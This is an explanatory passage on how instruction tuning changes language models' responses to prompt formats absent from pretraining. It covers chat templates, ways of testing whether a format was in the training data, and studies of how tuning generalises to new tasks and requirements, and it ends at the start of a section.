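# How instruction tuning affects responses to prompt styles absent from pretraining

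## What does instruction tuning change in a language model?

Instruction tuning is a stage in training a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It follows pretraining, a much longer stage in which the model learns to predict text. During instruction tuning, the model trains on requests paired with sample responses. Afterwards it tends to respond to a request, where before it would often just have continued the text. Developers can include only a limited range of requests and formats, but people later type whatever suits them, including shorthand, tables, half-filled forms and their own notations. Some of these formats never occurred in the pretraining text. Researchers know a fair amount about how tuned models handle new tasks and wordings, but much less about how they handle request formats absent from pretraining, or whether their confidence falls when they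 handle them badly.

### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and keep adjusting it so that the tokens that actually came next get higher probabilities. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (Gouvert, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that a model should learn that "red" and "wine" are likely to occur together, and "blue" and "wine" much less so. To write, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this until it picks a special token that marks the end or reaches its length limit.

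A base model is a model trained only to predict the next token. It continues a prompt with text that resembles its training text, where a question often appears in a list of other questions. Nothing in next-token prediction singles out questions as needing answers. For example, given the prompt "What is the capital of France?" from Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a base model might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy.

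Gouvert and colleagues gave their French base model, Lucie-7B, one solved question (the capital of Spain, Madrid) and then asked for the capital of France. The solved example was enough to elicit the correct answer, "Paris", but the model then went straight on to Italy, Great Britain, Switzerland, Portugal and Algeria, each with its capital.

*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) calls such cases "completion traps". One prompt asked for a creative solution to the troubles of Clara, a student with a part-time job and a heavy course load. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B added a question about how Clara could decide what steps to take. The base version of Gemma-3-12B added marking rules, with partial credit for good ideas, as though the request came from an exam paper. Coding prompts that ended with the mark that closes a block of code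 often got no output, probably because that mark often comes at the end of a document.

### Instruction tuning and the stages after it

Instruction tuning keeps the method of pretraining and changes the text. Developers assemble pairs of prompts and responses, from about a thousand pairs to a million or so, and train the model to predict the responses. The loss, which is the number that training pushes down, usually counts only the response tokens. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, give the standard formula, here in slightly simpler notation:

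$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{|R_i|} \log p\left(r_{i,j} \mid P_i, r_{i,1}, \ldots, r_{i,j-1}\right)}{\sum_{i} |R_i|}$$

Here, $P_i$ is the *i*-th prompt, $R_i$ is its sample response, $|R_i|$ is the number of tokens in that response, and $r_{i,j}$ is the *j*-th token. The formula takes the logarithm of the probability the model gave each response token, given the prompt and the response so far, then averages these logarithms and flips the sign. A token with probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the sum, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, so unlikely tokens contribute most. If a base model is more likely to continue a list of questions than to answer, the first token of an answer is one of these unlikely tokens. The prompt influences every prediction, but the model isn't trained to predict the prompt itself, so it gets no practice in writing users' questions.

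Instruction tuning conventionally leaves the prompt out of the loss. Chatterjee and colleagues tried 35 weightings of prompt and response tokens on five base models and three datasets, and the conventional weighting had the best average score in none of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because any single weighting would seldom beat all 34 others. The best weighting's average relative gain over the conventional one, about 6.6%, has a similar problem, because the best was picked from the same 35. The results are still a reason not to treat "instruction tuning" as one fixed procedure.

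Tuning also makes smaller adjustments than pretraining does. Lambert reports that the learning rate, which sets their size, is typically ten to a hundred times smaller. Behaviour can still change quickly. In an exercise from the book, a base model with about a billion parameters at first rambles, repeats the prompt and produces garbled role markers. After a few hundred training steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and then stops.

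Two further kinds of training usually follow. Preference optimisation raises the probability of responses that people or other models judged better and lowers the probability of those they judged worse. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, and training strengthens those that earn a high score, for instance because a program has confirmed that a mathematical answer is correct. Post-training means everything developers do after pretraining, including these stages, and the model they release at the end is called an instruct model.

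A study that compares a base model with its instruct version usually measures the effect of all of post-training, even if its title mentions only instruction tuning. *Gemma* (2024), the report on a family of open models from Google, calls the released chat models "instruction tuned", although they went through both supervised tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Cheng and colleagues compared released pairs from three model families and attributed the differences to "fine-tuning". To tell which stage caused a difference, researchers need copies of the model saved between stages. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published such copies for a family of open models whose Instruct version went through instruction tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning in turn.

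The word "base" can also mislead, because some base models have already been trained on instruction data. Ettinger and colleagues included it in the later training of their base model to prepare it for post-training. For Lucie-7B, the model that kept listing capitals, two collections of instructions made up 30% of the mix in the last phase of pretraining. Comparing such a base model with its instruct version understates the effect of instruction data, because both have been trained on some.

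### One request in four styles

A prompt style is the form in which a request comes (its wording, layout, role markers and notation), as distinct from what it asks. Someone who wants to know the capital of Peru could put the request in at least four ways:

- as a plain question: *What is the capital of Peru?*
- as a document for the model to continue: *The capital of Peru is*
- in a chat template: a marker that opens the user's turn, then the plain question, then a marker that closes the turn and another that opens the assistant's turn
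- in an invented notation: *Peru ∴ capital ⇒ ▢*, where the box stands for the missing item

The chat template is a fixed set of markers that show which text is the user's and which is the model's. Software adds the markers around whatever the user types, and chatbot users never see them. Many are special tokens, which are entries in the model's vocabulary that developers reserve for this purpose. Lambert describes three traditional roles: "system" for background instructions that the user does not see, "user" for the person's messages and "assistant" for the model's. The prompt ends just after the assistant's turn opens, so the natural continuation is a response. The model finishes its response by producing the marker that closes the turn, and the software then stops generating text.

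The four styles differ in where a model is likely to have met them:

| | Present in tuning | Absent from tuning |
|---|---|---|
| **Present in pretraining** | Plain question | Document to continue |
| **Absent from pretraining** | Chat template with special role markers | Invented notation |

The plain question counts as present in tuning because its wording appears there, though normally between role markers. The other placements describe typical models, and a particular model may differ.

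Tuned models learn chat templates from training examples, so their ability to use them doesn't show how they would handle a style they had never seen. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models whose developers gave the new chat markers random internal values before pretraining. Those values didn't change until mid-training, a stage that leads up to post-training, so pretraining taught the models nothing about the markers. The smaller model then learned them without trouble, but in the larger one the mismatch between the markers and ordinary tokens made training unstable. The developers fixed this by starting each marker from the average of the values for the word pieces that spell its name, followed by a short warm-up. Both models learned the chat style because training examples used it repeatedly.

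Even special markers sometimes appear in pretraining data. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), a study of tokens that are rare in models' training data, found that some special tokens that should have been completely untrained had apparently occurred in the training text. This is probably because code repositories and guides about language models quote them. Researchers therefore need to test whether a marker was absent from pretraining for each model.

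Text for the model to continue is the reverse case, common in pretraining but rare in tuning. The *Gemma* report warns that prompts without the role markers differ from the tuned models' training data and will very likely get worse output. In at least one study, the difference was small. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 21 instruct models short stories in which one character moves an object, sometimes while another is away, and tested where the models thought the other character believed the object was. Average accuracy was 59.4% when the story was bare text to complete and 62% when it came as a question inside each model's chat template, though the best models did no better with the template.

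The template does change how a model treats an unfinished sentence. When Cheng and colleagues placed one inside the user's turn, instruct models often commented on the scene or asked what the user wanted, whereas a base model would have finished the sentence. In this case, the template's turn markers seem to affect the response more than the sentence's wording does.

Only the invented notation requires the model to generalise to a new style, because it appears in neither pretraining nor instruction tuning. An unfamiliar style is a separate difficulty from an unfamiliar query, which asks for something the base model does not know. For example, a model may be unable to name the mayor of a small Peruvian village even when asked in plain English. Naming the capital of Peru is easy, so if a model fails to do so when asked in the invented notation, the style is probably the cause.

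### Answering, answering well and being sure

"Can the model cope with this style?" covers three separate questions. The first is whether the model answers at all instead of continuing the text. Given the notation above, it might write a similar line about Chile, with another empty box. The second is whether its answer is right (Lima) or wrong (Cusco). The third is whether its confidence in the answer is justified. The model can express this confidence through the probabilities it computes or state it in words. If the model is well calibrated, its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, about nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct.

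In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the first two separately. They gave several base models 500 mathematics questions and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge whether each response was an answer or a continuation, regardless of quality. The Qwen2.5 base models answered every time without a template. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, so the researchers called it a "nearly pure" base model. Both it and the Llama model answered more often with a suitable template, which described a conversation between a user and an assistant in ordinary words.

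Accuracy, by contrast, fell when a template was added. On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% with the bare question, 26.5% in a chat template from its own model family, and 0.0% in the template that had helped the other models. Only the text around the questions changed. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model did best with no template because its pretraining data included question-answer pairs. If so, it is another "base" model that had already received a good deal of tuning.

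How a study scores its models determines which of the three questions it can help answer. Trott and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to two candidate words, such as "garage" and "fridge". Because the model didn't write its own response, the result reflects the quality of the answer but not whether the model would have answered if left to write freely. A benchmark that marks freely written text gives zero to both a list of further questions and a clear wrong answer, so its score doesn't distinguish failing to answer from answering wrongly. Under both methods, a wrong answer scores the same whether the model gave it a probability of 51% or 99%.

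## How can we tell that a prompt style was absent from pretraining?

It is hard to show that a prompt style was absent from pretraining, because the training text runs to trillions of tokens, most of which nobody has read and many of which developers keep private. For evidence, researchers can search the training text, measure the probability the base model assigns to the prompt, invent a format after training has ended, or pick a model whose training text stops before the style existed. None of these methods is conclusive, and claims of absence have become harder to defend as developers put more instructions into pretraining.

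### Searching the training text

The most direct test needs a corpus that anyone can search. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) presents an engine that counts any string in up to 5 trillion tokens of open training text. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a string are therefore next to each other in the list, so the engine can count them by finding the positions of the first and last. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, this took under 20 milliseconds on average, regardless of the string's length.

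But long strings are nearly always missing from a corpus. In the same study, the researchers went through human-written documents token by token and checked how much of the text just before each token also occurred in a separate corpus of 360 billion tokens. At the median position, only the last six tokens did, which is four or five English words. A search for a whole prompt will therefore find nothing for almost any prompt, even an ordinary one. *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (Gonen, Iyer and colleagues, 2022) reports that only 9 of 108 prompts for sorting news stories by topic, such as "What is this article about?", were found in the training data of OPT, a language model from Meta.

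Searching for a very short string can make a prompt style seem present in pretraining when it was absent. The arrow in *Peru ∴ capital ⇒ ▢* is common in mathematical writing, but the model may never have seen it in a request. The most useful search strings are of intermediate length, such as a role marker or the fixed phrase that frames a request, and the researcher then has to read the matching documents.

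*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of search to the full training data of three open OLMo models, about 4.6 trillion tokens for the largest. The index includes post-training data, so a researcher can see which stage a match came from. In one example, a step of OLMo's calculation for a competition math problem appeared word for word in the post-training data. But OLMoTrace looks up the model's responses, not the user's prompts, and its matches can't continue past a full stop or a line break. A multi-line prompt form would therefore never match as a whole, even if the corpus contained an exact copy.

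An exact search can prove that a prompt style was present in the training data, but an empty result is only weak evidence that it was absent, because the data may contain something similar. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks the match, so the search finds only short fragments that many programs share. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets of more than 15 it fell 30 to 45 points behind on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked. Similarly, if someone replaces "Q:" and "A:" in a prompt with "Query:" and "Reply:", the exact string may be rare even though the model has been trained on many examples of the same pattern.

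A looser comparison looks for similar text instead of exact matches. In *Aligning Instruction Tuning with Pre-training*, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) converted pretraining documents and tuning examples into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar texts close together. They then plotted these on a two-dimensional map and compared how densely the two sets filled each region. They were looking for pretraining material that the tuning data lacked, and code and scientific literature stood out. Someone could also use the map to find tuning prompts in regions with little pretraining text. It would be a coarse test of style, though, because the map covers only a sample of the pretraining corpus and two dimensions can capture little of the variation in layout.

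### Perplexity and other evidence in the model

After their search found so few prompts, Gonen and colleagues turned to perplexity, which requires access to the model but not to its training text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) defines it as the "exponentiated average negative log-likelihood". For a text of $N$ tokens, that is:

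$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p\left(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}\right)\right)$$

Suppose a model assigns the four tokens of a prompt probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.83. On average, the uncertainty at each token is the same as in a choice among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A researcher testing whether a prompt style was absent from pretraining has to measure perplexity with the base model, because an instruct model has already been trained on its own chat template.

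Perplexity has no threshold above which a style counts as new. It also mixes style with content. A plain question about an obscure village may have a higher perplexity than an oddly formatted one about Lima, so a fair comparison uses the same request written in different styles. The average can still hide a single strange token. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If one of those tokens is instead a marker with a probability of one in a million, the perplexity rises only to about 2.3. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* compares pairs of prompts that differ in a few words and calculates how much of the difference in perplexity comes from those words. The same method could show whether a prompt is surprising because of its markers or its subject.

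Gonen and colleagues also hypothesized that models perform better on prompts with lower perplexity, and tested this on two base models, OPT and Bloom. Accuracy varied widely between prompts. On the news task, the biggest OPT model was right 40.9% of the time when asked "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% when asked for the most accurate label. Across all prompts for that task, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.77, so prompts with lower perplexity did much better. The correlation was negative but weaker for most other tasks, and slightly positive for film reviews.

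Later tests make the link between a prompt's perplexity and a model's performance look less like a general rule. *Monotonic Paraphrasing Improves Generalization of Language Model Prompting* (2024) found strong negative correlations on most tasks, but not on the news task, which had been the best case for the hypothesis. *FamiCom* (2024) reports that the link is no longer obvious on tasks with more reasoning steps. For Llama models, *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) found a weak correlation or none in about 45% of cases. Perplexity is still a reasonable measure of how unlikely a prompt is under a model, but it's a poor predictor of how well the model will respond.

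When a marker is a single token, the model's weights sometimes hold better evidence. Each token has an input embedding, a list of numbers that the model looks up when it reads the token. Developers commonly train with weight decay, which shrinks these numbers slightly at every step. Tokens that occur in the training text also get updates that counteract the shrinkage, but the embedding of a token that never occurs keeps shrinking. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests this on OLMoE-1B-7B, a model with public training text. None of the model's 251 tokens with near-zero embeddings occurred in a sample of 364 million training tokens, and every token that did occur had an embedding of ordinary size.

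The survey also found near-zero embeddings for chat tags in Kimi-Linear-48B-Base, including the tag that opens the user's turn. That is good evidence that its pretraining text never contained them. But an ordinary embedding isn't evidence that a tag did appear in pretraining. Many models use the same table to read tokens and to predict them, and training on prediction updates every entry, whether or not the token ever occurs. None of the 101 such models in the survey had near-zero entries.

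Near-zero embeddings can also interfere with tuning. In some newer architectures, one token with such an embedding can make the training software discard a whole batch's updates without an error message, and the token's embedding stays frozen. In one run of further pretraining on Telugu text, this happened on about a fifth of the steps. If a chat tag triggers the same fault, a model could be tuned on a new template without learning the tag.

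### Formats newer than the training text

A researcher who makes up a notation after a model's training has ended knows that the model has never seen it, even if the training text is secret. Once the researcher publishes the notation, later models may train on it. Generating new symbols at random for each experiment avoids this problem.

An invented format can still have familiar parts. For example, *Peru ∴ capital ⇒ ▢* uses the signs for "therefore" and "implies", and an empty box is a common way to mark a gap in an exercise. If a model answers "Lima", it may have recognised a fill-in-the-blank question, and if it fails, the signs' usual meanings may have misled it. We could therefore learn little from either result about how models handle a notation with no precedent.

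A cutoff date rules out whole families of styles at once. In 2023, OpenAI published the chat format that Qwen's models now use, so a corpus that really ends in 2022 can't contain it. Developers pretrain vintage models only on text from before a chosen historical date, early enough to exclude every chat with a computer. But a corpus can contain text from after its supposed cutoff, because a scan of an old book may include a modern introduction, and a web page with an old date may have been edited later. A cutoff also doesn't exclude older styles that resemble the new one. Catechisms, printed interviews and letters to advice columns alternated between questions and answers long before chatbots.

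### Instructions in the pretraining text

The more basic difficulty with recent models is that their pretraining often includes instructions, sometimes deliberately. In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) replaced ordinary pretraining text entirely with instructions.

The researchers started with queries that people had typed into chatbots, search engines and forums, and turned about 18 million of them into templates by replacing the specifics with blanks. For example, a query about converting one particular file format to another became a template for any two formats. A program then matched each web document with templates that could be filled in and answered using that document. A small language model filled in the blanks and built the answer, at least 80% of which had to come word for word from the document. Another model scored each pair of query and answer from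 1 to 5, and the researchers kept those that scored at least 4.

They applied this to two existing corpora, of about 23 billion and 300 billion tokens, and pretrained 1.8-billion-parameter models from scratch on the results. For comparison, they trained models of the same size on the original documents, using the same number of tokens. MixEval, in the table below, draws on standard academic benchmarks, and MT-Bench-101 rates answers to realistic requests.

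| Pretraining text | MixEval (%) | MixEval, hard version (%) | MT-Bench-101 (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 billion tokens, documents | 17.8 | 14.0 | 1.9 |
| 23 billion tokens, FineInstructions | 31.7 | 19.2 | 2.8 |
| 300 billion tokens, documents | 24.0 | 17.1 | 3.5 |
| 300 billion tokens, FineInstructions | 33.0 | 21.8 | 3.9 |

In direct comparisons on the larger corpus, a judge model preferred the FineInstructions model's responses to those of the document-trained model 63.6% of the time. Part of this advantage may come from the test format, because every question given to the two models had the labels "Instruction:" and "Answer:", and only the FineInstructions model had trained on them. A fairer comparison is with a model trained on 300 billion tokens of question-answer data from Nemotron-CC, an earlier project of this kind. That model scored 27.1% on MixEval, so training on questions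 doesn't by itself explain the result. Patel and colleagues think the variety of their queries made the difference.

The usual idea of a base model doesn't fit a model like this. It was trained on over four million templates drawn from real requests, so a prompt in the unfamiliar style would be an ordinary document for it to continue. Patel and colleagues expect it to do worse than a normal base model on perplexity, and they note that it gives low probabilities to short answers. Few developers go this far, but question-answer data can now matter even when it isn't the main part of pretraining. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning on base models, attributes the Qwen2.5 base models' ability to follow instructions to the large amount of synthetic data in their pretraining.

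### Do Qwen's base models know the chat template?

Alibaba's Qwen models show how hard it is to tell whether even one template was absent from pretraining. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, part of the developers' documentation, says the base models "do not know the predefined chat template", but the experimental evidence is mixed.

In Liu and colleagues' study of R1-Zero-like training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored higher with the question alone than with a few solved examples before it, the traditional way to prompt a base model. With four examples it averaged 23.8%, about 14 points below its score with the question alone. Liu and colleagues suspect that its developers pretrained it on question-answer pairs joined into continuous text. If so, the model learned to respond directly after a question, and any template interferes with that.

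But the same model still solved 50.6% of one set of 500 problems in the Qwen template, which uses the chat markers, compared with 69.0% without a template. This doesn't prove that the markers were in its pretraining text, because a model that has learned to answer bare questions might ignore unknown markers and answer the question between them.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, report a very different result for a newer and smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which produced "token-level gibberish" when given prompts in the chat format. They concluded that it can't parse the chat markers and switched to plain-text prompts. They mention this only in passing, in a study of another subject, and don't report how often it happened.

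Two other papers from the same year suggest the opposite. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B "already uses the correct chat template, even as a base model", while Llama-3.1-8B needed extra training to use one consistently. *DUET* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the gibberish, because it used Qwen3-1.7B-Base itself. It formatted every training and test prompt with the model's chat template, including its markers, and trained the model by reinforcement learning. That method strengthens correct responses, so it can't start if the model produces only gibberish.

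The difference in size can't explain this, so the cause probably lies in how the researchers ran the model. The software may have split the markers into ordinary characters instead of passing them on as single tokens. Or the model may have answered but not stopped. Base models often keep generating text after an answer. A program that extracts only the final result of a calculation would ignore the extra text, but a person reading the whole output might well call it gibberish. The questions also differed. *DUET* used mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, while Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen mostly asked open questions, such as what fascinates the model, and sampled the replies with a fair amount of randomness.

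Researchers could run a small experiment to settle why the reports differ. They would give Qwen3-1.7B-Base the same questions with the markers as single tokens, with the markers as ordinary characters, and with no markers, and count answers, continuations and gibberish separately. If gibberish appeared only when the markers were split into ordinary characters, the reports would be consistent. Even then, nobody outside Alibaba would know whether the pretraining text contained the markers. The embeddings wouldn't show this either, because the model uses the same table to read and predict tokens.

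### A scale of novelty

"Absent from pretraining" can describe anything from an unusual sentence to a new system of signs, so it helps to say what exactly is new. These are four versions of a question about Peru's capital:

| What is new | Example | Best evidence of absence |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | *Kindly furnish the name of Peru's seat of government* | Perplexity, compared with a plain version |
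| Layout | A form with "Peru" in one field and an empty field for the capital | A search for the form's fixed parts, including line breaks |
| Markers | A plain question between two newly coined tags | A search for the tags, or near-zero embeddings if each is a single token |
| Kind of task | *Name Peru's capital, replacing each vowel with the number of letters before it* | A rule made up after training |

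New wording is the mildest case. Of the 108 news prompts, 99 were new to OPT by exact search, but they used common words in common constructions. A new layout keeps the words but changes how they relate on the page, so the model has to infer what the blank field is for. A new marker is harder still, because a token that never occurred in training has no learned meaning, and the model must infer one from context or learn it in tuning.

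Unlike a new style, a new kind of task changes what the model has to do, not just the form of the prompt. A model could fail the vowel puzzle even when it's written in ordinary English, because it can't count letters reliably. To study style, researchers therefore need to keep the task the same and check that the model can do it when asked plainly.

A prompt can also be new at more than one level. *Peru ∴ capital ⇒ ▢* has an unusual layout but uses existing symbols. Replacing each symbol with an invented one would make the markers new too, and comparing the model's responses to the two versions would show how much it had relied on the symbols' usual meanings.

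## Does tuning carry over to instructions it did not include?

Developers can't include every possible request in the tuning data, so instruction tuning is useful only if it carries over to requests that weren't there. It does carry over, often to requests very different from the tuning examples, but less reliably when a new instruction contradicts something all those examples had in common. Most research on this concerns new kinds of task in plain English, not new prompt styles. The research is still relevant to styles, because a model that had learned only the tasks in its tuning data would probably fail on an unfamiliar notation.

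### Tasks held out of tuning

To test this, two groups of researchers in 2021 each sorted existing datasets by kind of task, tuned a model on some kinds and tested it on others.

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation and reading comprehension. For each dataset, they wrote ten templates that turned its examples into requests in ordinary English. To test one cluster, they tuned a base model with 137 billion parameters on the others. One cluster was natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, as "Ana lives in Peru" follows from "Ana lives in Lima". Before testing it, they removed its datasets from the tuning data, and the paraphrasing datasets too, because they were similar.

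The tuned model, FLAN, beat GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, on 20 of 25 datasets when the prompts contained no solved examples. This count uses only FLAN's best prompt template for each dataset, chosen on separate data. FLAN's scores on held-out tasks generally rose as the researchers added clusters of tasks to the tuning data, and they were much lower when the tuning examples had no written instructions.

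Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, also used 62 datasets and 12 kinds of task, but held out four kinds at once. Their model, T0, matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets with 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as GPT-3. It also did better on all 11 than the same model without the tuning.

Wei and colleagues found that tuning lowered scores on held-out tasks for models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but Sanh and colleagues found that it raised them for a model with 3 billion. Sanh and colleagues suggest that their model's different pretraining and their more varied prompts could explain the difference.

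Tuning helped less with tasks that already looked like text to continue. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven such tasks. Removing the instruction from the prompt raised T0's accuracy from about 34% to 58% on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely ending for a passage. So an instruction can lower accuracy when the text alone already shows what should come next.

In both studies, "unseen" tasks were absent from the tuning data, but not necessarily from the pretraining data. FLAN's base model had trained on web pages and dialogue, and Wei and colleagues acknowledged that this data may have included some test examples, though they found no evidence that this affected the results much. Sanh and colleagues checked that the data for their held-out tasks had not leaked into the pretraining text, but they still expected that text to include common kinds of task, since many websites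 list trivia questions with answers.

The prompt style was also familiar from tuning. FLAN's classification prompts ended with the word "OPTIONS" and a list of the allowed answers, so held-out classification tasks presented new questions in the same layout. For tasks with a fixed set of answers, T0's scores came from comparing the probabilities the model assigned to those answers, not from text it generated.

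### French and code in InstructGPT

Some evidence on free-form writing comes from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) made it from GPT-3 by supervised tuning followed by reinforcement learning (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). InstructGPT could often follow requests involving French or program code, although these were a tiny part of the tuning data.

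In one example, the prompt asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 wrote three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story. In another, the prompt asked what a list in a short program was for. GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options without picking one, while InstructGPT gave an explanation that was not quite correct. The habit of answering carried over in both cases, though the second shows that a model can learn to answer a kind of question without answering it well.

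Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour, not to measure it. They note that InstructGPT often replied in English to requests in other languages. They also found that GPT-3 could do these tasks if prompted more carefully, so tuning probably made existing abilities easier to use.

Tuning didn't carry over to every kind of question. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories instead of challenging the premise. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the tuning data had too few questions with false premises for the model to learn to challenge them.

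The same study shows that the 2021 experiments, which tested whether tuning carried over from one academic task to another, were weak evidence about the requests people actually make. Ouyang and colleagues tuned one version of GPT-3 on the FLAN dataset and another on T0, then tested both on prompts from OpenAI's customers. People preferred InstructGPT's responses to the FLAN version's 78% of the time and to the T0 version's 79% of the time. Classification and question answering, which are common in academic datasets, made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

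### New requirements for the response

People often add requirements to a request, such as a word limit. IFEval, a widely used test from 2023, has about 540 prompts covering 25 types of requirement that a short program can check. By 2025, many leading models scored above 80%, including some with only 2 billion parameters.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested whether these models had learned to follow requirements in general or just the types in IFEval. Their test, IFBench, adds 58 new types of requirement to 300 prompts drawn from real conversations with chatbots. One type requires the response to contain two statements for every question, and another requires, for example, every third word to be in French. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two of the leading models at the time, scored below 50%. Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion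 parameters, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench.

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to the older requirements. But they also deliberately chose difficult requirements, such as writing every third word in French, which would be hard even with practice. The gap therefore reflects difficulty as well as novelty. More than a year later, *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) still described IFBench as the more challenging test.

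A smaller experiment in the study separates the two better by keeping the type of requirement fixed and changing the numbers. The researchers trained a model on requirements such as "at most N sentences" with N between 20 and 40, then tested it with N between 1 and 20. It did consistently worse than a model trained on the test range. A third model, trained on a wider range that included the test values, did about as well as the second, and often better. The numbers in the training examples must therefore have affected how well the skill carried over.

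Pyatkin and colleagues then wrote 29 more types of requirement for training, different from those in IFBench, and combined them with the 25 from IFEval. They trained with reinforcement learning, rewarding each requirement that a response met. The table shows the results for an earlier version of Tülu 3, which had already been through instruction tuning and preference optimisation. On AlpacaEval 2, a judge model rates responses to general requests.

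| Training | IFEval (%) | IFBench (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Reward for meeting requirements | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| The same, plus a reward for general quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Training on more types of requirement helped the model meet new ones, but the model also began to neglect the request itself. In one example, it had to find the most profitable price cut for a flower shop and include certain words in its response. The trained model kept repeating those words instead of doing the calculation. Adding a reward for general quality mostly fixed this but also removed most of the gain on IFBench.

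The researchers also compared reinforcement learning with preference optimisation on the same prompts and requirements. Reinforcement learning scored 10 points higher on IFEval (89.7% against 79.7%), whose requirements were in the training data, but only about one point higher on IFBench (30.6% against 29.3%). Most of its advantage was therefore on requirements included in training.

*VerIF* (2025) found a similar pattern after reinforcement learning on five types of requirement, including length, keywords and style. Scores rose for most types in IFEval, including some missing from the training data, but rose more for the types the model had trained on.

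### Instructions that conflict with the usual task

An instruction can also require the opposite of what a model normally does. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026), researchers told instruct models to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, give the opposite of a text's sentiment, or double the answer to a sum. For example, a model told to choose a wrong option for the capital of Peru should pick any option except Lima.

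A model that doesn't know the capital might pick a wrong option by accident. The researchers therefore counted only the questions that the model answered correctly under the ordinary instruction:

$$\text{failure rate} = \frac{\text{questions with the true answer under both instructions}}{\text{questions with the true answer under the ordinary instruction}}$$

They tested five sizes of Qwen3.5, each with three wordings of every instruction. These are the averages for a reading test with four options and for film reviews, which were either positive or negative:

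| Parameters (billions) | Reading: ordinary accuracy (%) | Reading: failure rate (%) | Reviews: ordinary accuracy (%) | Reviews: failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70.2 | 95.7 | 82.5 | 93.6 |
| 2 | 81.1 | 98.0 | 84.6 | 84.1 |
| 4 | 90.6 | 80.7 | 89.1 | 36.8 |
| 9 | 92.8 | 25.1 | 90.4 | 49.9 |
| 27 | 95.0 | 4.2 | 92.0 | 8.6 |

The smallest models could do the tasks but almost always ignored the change. The largest model usually followed it, but larger models didn't always do better. On one set of sums, the failure rate rose from about 5% with 9 billion parameters to about 18% with 27 billion.

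On film reviews, the 9-billion-parameter model probably followed some of the three wordings and ignored others. Its overall failure rate was 49.9%, about what guessing between the two possible answers would produce, but the rate differed greatly between wordings, with a standard deviation of 37 points.

For multiple-choice questions and reviews, the researchers switched off the model's reasoning mode and took its answer from its probabilities for the first token. This made the tasks harder, because the model had to find the true answer and then avoid it without writing anything down. Small models might comply more often if they could work in steps. The method also forces an answer, so the study shows whether the models followed the instruction but not whether they would have objected to it or asked what it meant.

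### A dispute over changed rules

When a tuned model ignores a change like this, the cause could be the training method or the training examples. Two studies from 2025 reached different conclusions about which matters more. Both studies tuned models on a single narrow task, rather than the broad mix of tasks used in ordinary instruction tuning.

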